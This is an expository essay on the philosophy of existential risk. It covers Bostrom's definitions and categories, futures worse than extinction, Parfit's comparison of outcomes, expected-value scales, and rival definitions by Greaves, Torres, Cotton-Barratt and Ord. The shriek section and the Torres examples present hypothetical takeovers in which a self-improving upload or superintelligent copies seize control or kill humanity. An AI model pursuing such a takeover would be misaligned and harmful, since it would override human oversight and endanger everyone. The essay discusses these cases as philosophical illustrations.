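# Existential risk and hyper-existential catastrophe: Bostrom's concept, outcomes worse than extinction, and Tomasik's astronomical suffering

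## How whole futures are compared

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will come to an early end or permanently lose most of the good future now open to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002). "Humanity" here means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including descendants who are no longer biologically human.

Two very different outcomes fit that description. Everyone might die painlessly next year, or people and their descendants might live on for millions of years in conditions so bad that they would be better off not existing. Bostrom's concept puts both outcomes in one class because humanity loses its good future either way. Some later writers call the second kind, an outcome much worse than extinction, a hyper-existential catastrophe.

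Brian Tomasik is an essayist on ethics and animal welfare. He earned a degree in computer science at Swarthmore College, worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing from 2009 to 2013, and then helped to start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing long-term suffering, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. In his writing from 2011 onwards, Tomasik measured a future by the suffering it contained, whereas Bostrom measured it by how much of humanity's potential it fulfilled. Deciding whether one concept can cover both the loss of a good future and the arrival of a terrible one requires some way of comparing whole futures.

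### Risk and its dimensions

Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists several standard senses of the word "risk". In the plainest sense, a risk is an unwanted event that may or may not occur, as lung cancer is for smokers. The word can also mean the cause of such an event (smoking), its probability, or its probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. Calling an event unwanted means that somebody judges it bad by some standard, so people with different standards can disagree about whether it is a risk at all. For example, most people would dread a world in which nobody had children any more, but supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whom Bostrom mentions in passing, hope for it.

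Bostrom measured the size of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk. Severity, which he at first called intensity, is how badly the event would affect each of them. Probability is the best current estimate of how likely the event is. Scope and severity together make a grid, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
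| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

The grid does not show probability, which Bostrom meant subjectively. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the decision-makers could not yet rule it out.

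"Terminal" risks include those that would irreversibly cripple their victims as well as those that would annihilate them. A life sentence in prison is therefore classed with death, and permanent enslavement with genocide. Few people would insist that these fates are all equally bad, but the grid has only two columns, so a fate worse than death goes in the same column as death.

### A line with extinction at zero

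Expected value combines severity and probability. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory is that a rational person maximises this sum, with "utility" in place of value, though the theory faces four major challenges. One of them, the problem of infinite or unbounded value, is hard to avoid when discussing the whole future.

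The sum needs a value for each whole future, and it is not obvious how to assign one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the philosophers Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) do it by comparing futures with gambles. They give extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Every other future gets its value from a gamble that is exactly as good. For example, a guaranteed future that is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is worth 0.5. The method requires a moral view that can rank every pair of prospects consistently, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable views cannot do this.

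MacAskill (2025) gives an example on this scale in *Better Futures*. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century, and the future, if it survives, will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future the best feasible one, with the risk of extinction unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

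This sum includes no negative numbers. MacAskill's essays are mostly about making good futures better and set aside futures that are bad on balance, although he grants that preventing such futures might be the top priority on some values. The same method of gambles can also assign negative values. If a coin toss between the best feasible future and some hell is exactly as good as certain extinction, that hell is worth −1. If it takes a 99 per cent chance of the best future to make up for a 1 per cent chance of the hell, the hell is worth −99. In general, if the gamble is exactly as good as extinction when the chance of the best future is *p*, the hell is worth −*p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who would refuse the gamble at any odds short of certainty cannot place the hell on this scale, since no finite number is low enough.

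Suppose one of MacAskill's 80 percentage points leads to a hell. If the hell has a value of −1, the expected value drops only modestly, from 0.08 to 0.069. If it has a value of −99, the expected value drops to about −0.91, and certain extinction would be better. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how far below zero a hell lies, which varies between moral views.

The line has flourishing futures near the top, wasted ones just above zero, and hells below zero. The word "wasted" can mislead, because it can cover the "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, with war gone and the Earth's wild places restored. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation puts to good use, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one twenty-billionth of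 what is feasible. The common-sense utopia, which keeps to the solar system, would achieve less still, and on the line it is barely distinguishable from extinction. These fractions are small only in comparison with what is feasible, and one of the pair conceded in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that they make such futures sound barren or neutral, and that this impression would be mistaken.

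Zero is a convention too, as it is on the Celsius scale. It stands for the world after human extinction, where fish, birds and insects live on, as do any civilisations around other stars. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) defines the value of humanity's future as the amount of value that would disappear if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. Animals on Earth affect this amount, because people change how many of them live and how well, but aliens whom humanity never meets do not, because their lives are the same either way. Greaves notes that some writers think humans so harmful to other species that early extinction would be a net gain, which puts the ordinary human future below zero. Others may suspect that the world at zero is itself miserable. Tomasik has reason to take that possibility seriously, since the EA Forum, a discussion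 site of the effective altruism movement, gives him much of the credit for founding the field of wild animal welfare. Zero can still serve as a reference point, but "better than extinction" then means better than a particular world, which may contain a good deal of joy and misery.

The extinction baseline is the value of a world in which humanity ends soon and painlessly. The end is assumed to be painless so that the suffering of the dying does not affect the comparison. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. A famine that kills everyone over ten years involves far more suffering than a gas that kills everyone in their sleep, but both lead to the same absence of people. A slow and agonising extinction therefore ranks somewhat below the baseline.

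### Peace, 99 per cent and 100 per cent

Extinction became the obvious point of comparison in large part because of the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit took for granted that each outcome was worse than the one before. He asked whether the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war was greater than the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone.

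Parfit believed, without citing a survey, that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. The first difference is larger in number of deaths. With a little under five billion people alive in 1984, the 99 per cent war would have killed well over four billion, and killing the rest would have added fewer than fifty million. Parfit nonetheless thought the second difference was very much greater.

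His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, everything up to now would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the war that kills 99 per cent of people could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that history, which would be lost if everyone died. The argument depends on the survivors being able to rebuild. If they were stuck in subsistence farming for good, their future would be much closer in value to extinction, which is one reason later writers treat a permanent collapse of civilisation alongside extinction.

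Parfit expected two groups who agree about little else to support his view. Classical utilitarians, for whom value lies in the sum of happiness, would follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in calling the destruction of mankind by far the greatest conceivable crime. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, would agree because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

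Both groups assume that the missing future would have been good. Write *V* for the value of everything that would have followed the 99 per cent war. If the last survivors are killed too, the loss is their own lives plus *V*. Parfit's conclusion needs *V* to be large and positive, which a future of a billion years does not guarantee. About fifty pages earlier, Parfit imagined two hells at the end of history. In Hell One, the last generation is ten innocent people who each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, it is ten million people who each suffer just as badly for fifty years less a day. He found it very implausible to deny that the far greater sum of suffering makes Hell Two worse. He also held that this kind of badness has no upper limit, so one more person in extreme agony is always just as bad, however many others there are. Parfit calls the lives in these hells "much worse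 than nothing". It would therefore have been better if their generation had never existed, which makes both hells worse than extinction.

How the three outcomes compare also depends on the moral view used. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so a long and happy future that never happens is an immense loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so the difference between the two wars shrinks towards what the last survivors lose. A suffering-focused view puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, so whether the loss of the future is a disaster depends on how much suffering that future would have contained.

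Parfit's ranking nevertheless became influential. In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard, a philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, discusses how Parfit's writing motivated the modern movement to study and reduce existential risks. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites two attempts to quantify the loss. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction "very conservatively" at 600 trillion dollars, and another estimate made a war that kills everyone something like a million times worse than one that kills 99 per cent. The two figures come from different methods and it would be unwise to rely on either, but they show how sharply some writers had come to distinguish extinction from other disasters.

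One natural approach, according to Greaves, is to count any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three types, which EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* lists as extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The words "or worse" set no lower limit. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, a future worth 0.01 and a future worth −99 both qualify, although the distance between them is about a hundred times the distance between extinction and the best feasible future.

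Bostrom saw in 2002 that the benchmark assumes being alive is no worse than not existing, as does his category of sudden extinction. He wrote that if humanity one day chose to die out, and if Silenus, the companion of Dionysus in Greek myth, was right to tell King Midas that it is better not to exist, then the collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. The assumption also fails in a hell, where an early end would be a relief to the people living there.

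## Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom was a philosopher at Yale when the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published his paper on existential risk in March 2002. Novelists and scientists had been imagining the end of humanity for about two centuries, but mostly one threat at a time, such as a comet, a plague or a nuclear war. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the study of existential risk as a unified field from Bostrom's paper because it dealt with all the threats together and looked beyond extinction to any disaster that would stop humanity from flourishing as it might have. They call his definition perhaps the most canonical to date. In 2013, Bostrom reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and replaced his first list of catastrophes with a new one.

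Bostrom calls a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his 2002 grid, these are the risks that are both global and terminal.

### The 2002 wording

A war that killed 99% of people would not annihilate humanity, so it would be an existential catastrophe only under the second half of the definition, if the survivors never recovered. Bostrom thought this was possible, since civilisation might collapse after an all-out nuclear war, and he was unsure whether people in stone-age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals.

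Bostrom treats probability as subjective, so this doubt is enough to make such a war an existential risk. He calls the 1945 atomic test the first human-made existential risk. Before the test, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the bomb project, ordered a study of whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. In 2013 Bostrom compared such cases to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Anyone who doesn't know whether the lion is there has good reason to avoid the cave.

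Bostrom suggests reading "intelligent" in the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" as able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. It would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if people turned themselves into another species or intelligent machines replaced them. But it might be one if the new beings had far worse lives than humans do, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded.

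In 2013, Bostrom counted every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if another intelligent species evolved on Earth a hundred million years later. Read literally, his definition would exclude that case, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would exist again. He thought it far from certain that a successor would evolve, especially if the great apes had died out too, and a successor might lack the qualities that give people reason to value intelligent life.

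The word "permanently" excludes most of history's horrors from the definition. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be "extremely horrible", but humanity could eventually recover. He classes it as a global endurable risk, along with conventional world wars and temporary dark ages, though it could still be terminal for the groups it persecuted. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if its rulers could use surveillance or mind control to prevent any uprising forever, even though its first ten years would be no worse.

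Bostrom treats a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in much the same way. It might be terminal for the cities most likely to be hit, but he says flatly that it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. His own standard doesn't seem to allow that much confidence. He concedes a few pages later that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war are poorly understood, and anyone reasonably unsure about the effects of a smaller one would have to call it an existential risk too, though a slight one.

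Bostrom never put a number on "drastically". The institute's page compares the loss to what a life sentence or severe brain damage is for an individual. In describing existential catastrophes, Bostrom writes of an "extremely narrow band" of what is possible, or of values realised only to a "minuscule degree". He counts it as a success if humanity realises a "reasonably large part" of its potential before the universe runs down. A future that achieved a fifth of what was possible would lie between these descriptions, and he does not say whether it would count as an existential catastrophe.

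The hardest word in the definition is "potential", which Bostrom tied in 2002 to posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater abilities than people have now. It follows that a peaceful world whose technology stayed at its current level would be an existential disaster. Bostrom says that without technology humanity could not avoid such a disaster, because failing to develop technology is itself one. Beard and Torres trace this position to a utilitarianism that aims at the greatest total wellbeing and to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. A reader who shares neither commitment can accept the wording of the definition and still disagree with Bostrom about which futures it covers.

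Bostrom raises one such disagreement himself. Many people now alive would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to contain as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then unless medicine or cryonics saved them. The 150,000 deaths a day that he cites would be part of a disaster already under way. Bostrom calls the "if" loaded and leaves the matter open.

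Bostrom's reasons for putting extinction and permanent failure in one class are largely practical, and they apply as much to a permanent hell as to extinction. In the original journal text, he points out that nobody can deal with these risks by trial and error, and that existing institutions and fears developed in response to smaller dangers. Protection from these risks is also a public good, which markets tend to undersupply, and the harm extends to all future generations.

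Torres had earlier proposed to keep the term for extinction alone, but *A New Typology of Risks* (2015) defends the broad class on similar grounds. Recovery is impossible by definition after either kind of disaster, so nobody can learn from it to avoid another. Torres also finds it hard to tell whether total annihilation is worse than a survivable disaster that never gets better. The answer matters little to a government that wants to prevent both, but it matters a great deal if preventing one makes the other more likely.

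### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks by outcome. He took the names of the categories from T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, in which the world ends with a whimper rather than a bang, and from the title of a book by the philosopher John Earman.

In a bang, a relatively sudden disaster kills everyone, by accident or by design. One of Bostrom's examples is an engineered virus. Australian researchers had recently tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and had instead made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, but a similar change might make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers soon published their results. A terrorist with better tools could design a virus that spread for a long time before anyone fell ill and then killed most of the people infected.

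In a crunch, people live on but can never develop into posthumanity. For example, a religious or ecological movement might take over the world, use advanced surveillance to stay in power, and halt technological progress. Bostrom gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type. Most of the characters in that novel are content, but a regime that kept its subjects in misery would be a crunch for the same reason.

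In a shriek, humanity reaches only a very narrow form of posthumanity. Bostrom imagines that engineers learn to copy a human mind onto a computer before anyone has built human-level artificial intelligence. The copy, called an upload, keeps the original person's memories and values. More hardware makes it more intelligent, and it then improves itself until it is far more intelligent than everyone else. It can probably stop other people from uploading if it wants to. The world then reflects the preferences of one selfish upload.

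Bostrom adds in parentheses that in the worst case such a world would be "worse than worthless". That would make it worse than extinction, but he does not put it in a separate class. He calls the upload's world a shriek because it realises only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. The same reason would apply whether the upload covered the galaxy with statues of itself or filled it with prisoners.

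A whimper takes longer to happen. Uploads and intelligent machines could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves deliberately, so they could evolve much faster than animals. Some, which Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on activities with no economic return, such as play. Others would put everything into growth. If somebody could enforce property rights across cosmic distances, the hobbyists would keep what they had, though their share of the whole would shrink. Otherwise their competitors would eventually drive them to extinction, and the activities that survived might have no value by present standards and might not even involve consciousness.

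A society could tax everyone else to protect its hobbyists, but it would then lose ground to societies that did not. Bostrom therefore suspects that the only solution may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government. He presents the whole argument as a suggestive narrative and does not claim to have proved it.

Besides the upload, the 2002 paper allows for a life worse than none in its treatment of bangs. Bostrom does not count collective suicide as an existential disaster if the people involved rightly agree with Silenus that it is better not to exist. He notes that Arthur Schopenhauer also held this view but, for reasons specific to his system, did not advocate suicide. If humanity killed itself because it mistakenly agreed with Silenus, that would be an existential disaster, though Bostrom thought this extremely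 unlikely. Under the 2002 definition, deciding whether a particular extinction counted therefore required judging whether life had been worth continuing.

In Bostrom's subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit, so his figure is hard to compare with later ones. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total at 10 to 20 per cent for the century. Two other estimates covered only human extinction, leaving out existential disasters that people survive. An informal poll, mainly of academic experts, had produced a median of 19 per cent by 2100, and the British government's Stern Review on climate change had assumed a 0.1 per cent chance each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a hundred years.

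None of the four shows how much of the danger lies in outcomes worse than extinction. In 2002 Bostrom gave only a rough comparison, calling crunches much less probable than bangs and saying that shrieks had a substantial probability. The division of the 25 per cent matters to anyone who thinks a hell would be far worse than extinction, because a one-percentage-point chance of hell could outweigh all the rest.

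### The 2013 revision

In Bostrom's 2013 wording, an existential risk threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" makes explicit a point Bostrom made in 2002, that an end forced by the physical limits of the universe is not a catastrophe if humanity has already achieved a good part of its potential. The addition of "desirable" matters more. Without it, "potential" would include the potential to build torture chambers on a thousand planets, and losing only that potential would hardly be a loss. Researchers still use the 2013 wording. For example, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives it as the definition at the start.

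Bostrom also replaced the bangs and whimpers with four classes. Three of them refer to technological maturity, the point at which humanity's productive power and control over nature come close to the greatest feasible. The fourth, extinction, counts only if it happens before that point.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bangs |
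| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunches |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of the possible value and cannot be put right | Shrieks, and whimpers that follow from a bad start |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Whimpers such as conquest by aliens |

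Permanent stagnation comes in three forms. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, progress may level off far below technological maturity, or civilisation may repeatedly collapse and recover until humanity dies out. Bostrom doubted that such a cycle would last, because each round gives humanity another chance to reach maturity or die out. Flawed realisation has two forms. In an ephemeral realisation, things start well but are bound to decay, perhaps because rival factions use up the resources of space in a race to colonise it. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity has mature technology but never puts it to good use. For instance, intelligent machines might replace people and run a rich and capable civilisation without being conscious. Humanity in Bostrom's broad sense would survive, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

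Bostrom says he defines extinction and permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, and the other two classes normatively. An observer could tell whether either of the first two had happened by checking only survival and technology, without any view about what is good. Bostrom compares existential risk in this respect to the concept of democracy. Everyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but nobody can settle some doubtful cases without making a value judgment.

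People could bring about a flawed realisation while believing they had done well. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on one, they would run a serious existential risk, because the future that looks best when they choose may waste nearly all of humanity's potential. He therefore argues for keeping options open. Humanity should first become wiser and more capable, without corrupting its values, and then settle its ultimate aims. Both extinction and a permanent hell would close off those options, since nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

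Flawed realisations can differ greatly in how bad they are. Bostrom calls a realisation "dismally" flawed when it makes possible only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have had. If the threshold were, for illustration, 5 per cent of that value, and the value humanity could have had were set at 1, a future worth 0.04 would qualify. So would one worth −99, as it does when extinction is the benchmark. A negative value is not strictly a small part of anything, but it qualifies because it is below any positive threshold.

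Bostrom's examples of unconsummated realisation also involve something good being missing, with nobody in agony. Consciousness is absent or much scarcer than it could have been, minds are far less happy than they might have been, or a future full of happy minds lacks some other ingredient. Bostrom treats even the suffering of wild animals as a matter of omission, saying in a note that if helping animals that suffer in nature is an important value, a technologically mature humanity that failed to help them might count as a flawed realisation.

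Bostrom expects general agreement that a future is dismally flawed if a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and leaves its great technological powers unused. Such lives may well be worse than nothing, which would make the whole future worse than extinction. However, it still counts as a flawed realisation because it falls short of what those powers could have achieved. Bostrom marked a "hellish" level beyond the end of his severity axis, but said in a note that he would not explore it.

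His argument helps explain the omission. He assumed for simplicity that people's lives usually have significant positive value, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or a hundred million lives. With computer-based minds spread through space, the number of possible lives rises to 10<sup>52</sup>. Like Parfit's argument, the calculation depends on those lives being good on balance. If they were bad enough to count as negative, survival would be an immense disaster by the same calculation.

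### The two concessions of 2013

Bostrom's definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad. It includes every premature extinction, even one that would be relatively benign under some theories of value, though he thought it reasonable to suppose that most would be bad.

This removes the exception he had made for Silenus in 2002. If humanity rightly concluded that it was better not to exist and acted on this before reaching technological maturity, its extinction would now count as an existential catastrophe, though one that was for the best. In another note, Bostrom wrote that humanity would ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia in case long and careful deliberation showed a quick end to be preferable, which he thought fairly unlikely. He wanted people to become wise enough first not to use these means by mistake. If they used them after reaching technological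 maturity, their extinction would no longer be premature in his sense and would fall outside the first class.

The change lets a follower of Schopenhauer and a utilitarian who hopes for 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives agree on whether an extinction is an existential catastrophe, and argue separately about whether to regret it. But it also makes the technical term conflict with ordinary English, in which a beneficial catastrophe is close to a contradiction. The two would still have to agree about value before they could call a future a flawed realisation. That label compares the future with what it could have been, not with extinction, so it can apply to a future that is pleasant to live in.

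Bostrom also conceded that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad or that reducing the risk of them is right. One might be beneficial, for instance, if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have occurred.

Suppose a permanent tyranny of torture is certain to begin next year, but an asteroid painlessly kills everyone this year. The asteroid causes an existential catastrophe, but it also prevents a worse one. Permanent stagnation could do the same. If a collapse left people as subsistence farmers forever, they could not build the machines the tyranny needs.

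In this story, the probability of existential catastrophe is 100 per cent with or without the asteroid. Total existential risk is therefore the same in both futures, and maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, gives no reason to prefer either. To say that the tyranny is worse, one needs a ranking of existential catastrophes. Bostrom relies on such a ranking when he writes of a worse catastrophe, but his four classes do not supply one, because they sort catastrophes by how humanity fails.

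### Suffering that ends

The word "endurable" has drawn a different kind of objection. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that world wars, plagues and AIDS were tragic for those affected, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. He said they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species.

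*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks this passage as callous. It argues that Bostrom defines existential risk so narrowly that no event in recorded history can qualify, and that he comes dangerously close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples on the ground that something of "humanity" survived. It also argues that genocide meets his own definition, because those who commit it want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. The political theorist Hannah Arendt described the concentration camps as laboratories for testing changes in human nature.

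In his 2002 paper, Bostrom explains that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is "acceptable or not very serious"; it means that humanity could eventually recover from it. His grid places genocide in the terminal column with existential risk, and the two differ in scope. A catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone. The permanent enslavement of humankind would qualify even if billions of people survived. In 2013, Bostrom also separated how long a harm lasts for humanity from how badly it affects its victims. He renamed the terminal column "crushing", which covers death and any permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. His example of a crushing risk of global scope is a short-lived worldwide tyranny.

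The argument about genocide is harder to dismiss. The destruction of a people is permanent, so Bostrom has to say that it does not curtail the potential of humanity as a whole drastically enough to count as an existential catastrophe. This follows easily for someone who adds up wellbeing over billions of years. It is less obvious on the view of the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes with some sympathy in 2013. Adams regards the human future as a shared project that includes particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". On that view, genocide removes something irreplaceable from the project, and we cannot judge how drastic the loss is from the number of people who might live later.

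Bostrom's reply also leaves the order of priority unchanged. In one possible future, a tyrant tortures the whole population of the world for a thousand years and then falls, after which humanity recovers and flourishes for billions of years. In another, technology stops permanently at about its present level, and people live contentedly on Earth until the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Only the second future is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. If value adds up as he assumes, that is the right result, because the billions of good years outweigh the thousand terrible ones. Someone with a suffering-focused view would choose the second future.

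## Rival definitions

Bostrom never precisely defined "permanently", "drastically" or "potential", and whether a hard case counts as existential can depend on how a reader interprets any one of them. Later philosophers have tried to be more exact. The fullest attempt is Greaves's survey of four kinds of definition, based on premature extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. She doubts that any argument for one over the others is conclusive, and mostly wants writers to be clear about which they are using. Some of the definitions exclude a permanent hell, and most of those that include it give it the same label as a painless extinction.

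### Premature extinction

The simplest definition is the extinction of the human species. Greaves rejects it because, as Bostrom points out, humanity cannot last forever and so only a premature end matters, and because a species can disappear without disaster. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines natural selection turning *Homo sapiens* over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species called *Gedanken experimentus*. No humans would remain, but few people would regret it. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

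Greaves therefore amends the candidate to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's wording omits "sentient", so his civilisation of unconscious machines would count as survival under it but as extinction under hers. She adds in a note that even this extinction need not be a catastrophe, since the machines might later create many happy beings of some other kind.

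Torres also describes a Problem of Bad Extinction, in which the first mind that engineers copy onto a computer belongs to a religious extremist. The copy multiplies, its descendants become superintelligent, and they kill every human being before settling the cosmos and flourishing there indefinitely. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and prospered, so the massacre is not an existential catastrophe under either Bostrom's wording or Greaves's amended candidate. Torres tentatively suggests adding that the victims may be the present population or any future population "that we care about". Torres keeps Bostrom's broad sense of "terminal", which includes a lasting and drastic loss of quality of life, so this version covers a permanent hell but does not distinguish it from extinction.

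The extinction candidate does separate them, but only by leaving hell out, since people in a hell are still alive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show the problem with an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage happened when the regime took power, because after that something was bound to wipe humanity out eventually. Greaves gives further cases that the candidate misses, such as climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come sooner.

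### Value lost in fact

To include these cases, Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad or worse. The definition has to include worse events to cover a hellish future. *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of Forethought's paper on the limits of existential risk, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction", which, read literally, excludes a future a hundred times worse.

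In Greaves's first version of the benchmark, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. A permanent hell easily qualifies, since it destroys all the value the future would have had and makes the future's value negative.

One drawback is that nobody can apply this definition with certainty at the time. If a dictator takes over the world and the regime seems likely to last forever, most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe. If the regime unexpectedly falls after fifty years, the takeover was never one under this definition. Greaves does not think this is a serious problem for prevention, because people can still estimate beforehand how likely a takeover is to cause a permanent loss.

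In her other example, somebody helps a pedestrian across a road. The short delay changes who meets whom, and so which children people have, and a century later this leads to a permanent world dictatorship. On the first version, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but admits that it may be right. That conclusion would not give anyone a reason to stop helping pedestrians, because walking past is just as likely to lead to disaster, and just as unpredictably.

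A rule that counted only the harm that is part of the event itself would exclude the road crossing, but it would also exclude the central cases of existential catastrophe. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 would count as a catastrophe, since the deaths were part of it. The first day of a permanent hell, however, contains only one day's suffering, and almost everything that makes it an existential catastrophe comes later. Extinction would be excluded too, because most of the loss lies in the centuries that never happen.

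Greaves considers another repair, requiring that the chain of causes be reasonably predictable, or robust enough to survive small changes at the start. This would exclude the road crossing but include the dictator's seizure of power. But if the definition depends on what people could have predicted, it seems simpler to measure the loss in expected value in the first place.

### Expected value lost

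Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed such a definition eight years earlier because of a second imaginary regime, which also controls the world but leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. They found it unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. People have the same reasons to avoid it as the first, so it would be odd to say it isn't one. But if humanity later escaped, the loss would not have been permanent, so it would also be odd to say it was.

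Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential is a matter of degree, and defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". On this definition, if a regime takes over but people might still escape it, humanity suffers one catastrophe at the takeover and another if the chance of escape later disappears, since each event removes most of the expected value that was left. If people do escape, their escape is an "existential eucatastrophe", from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such an event existential hope, and suggest that the origin of life on Earth was probably an early eucatastrophe.

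Greaves turns the definition into an inequality. Let *E* be the expected value of the future before taking the event into account, *E*<sub>C</sub> its expected value given the event, and *E*<sub>X</sub> its expected value given immediate and painless extinction. The event is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*<sub>C</sub> > *α*(*E* − *E*<sub>X</sub>),

where *α* is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

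Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 and extinction is worth 0. With *α* at 90 per cent, an event must reduce the expected value by more than 90 to qualify as an existential catastrophe. An event that reduces it to 0 causes a loss of 100 per cent, and one that reduces it to −100 causes a loss of 200 per cent. Both qualify, and the definition does not distinguish between them, so judging which is worse requires comparing the losses.

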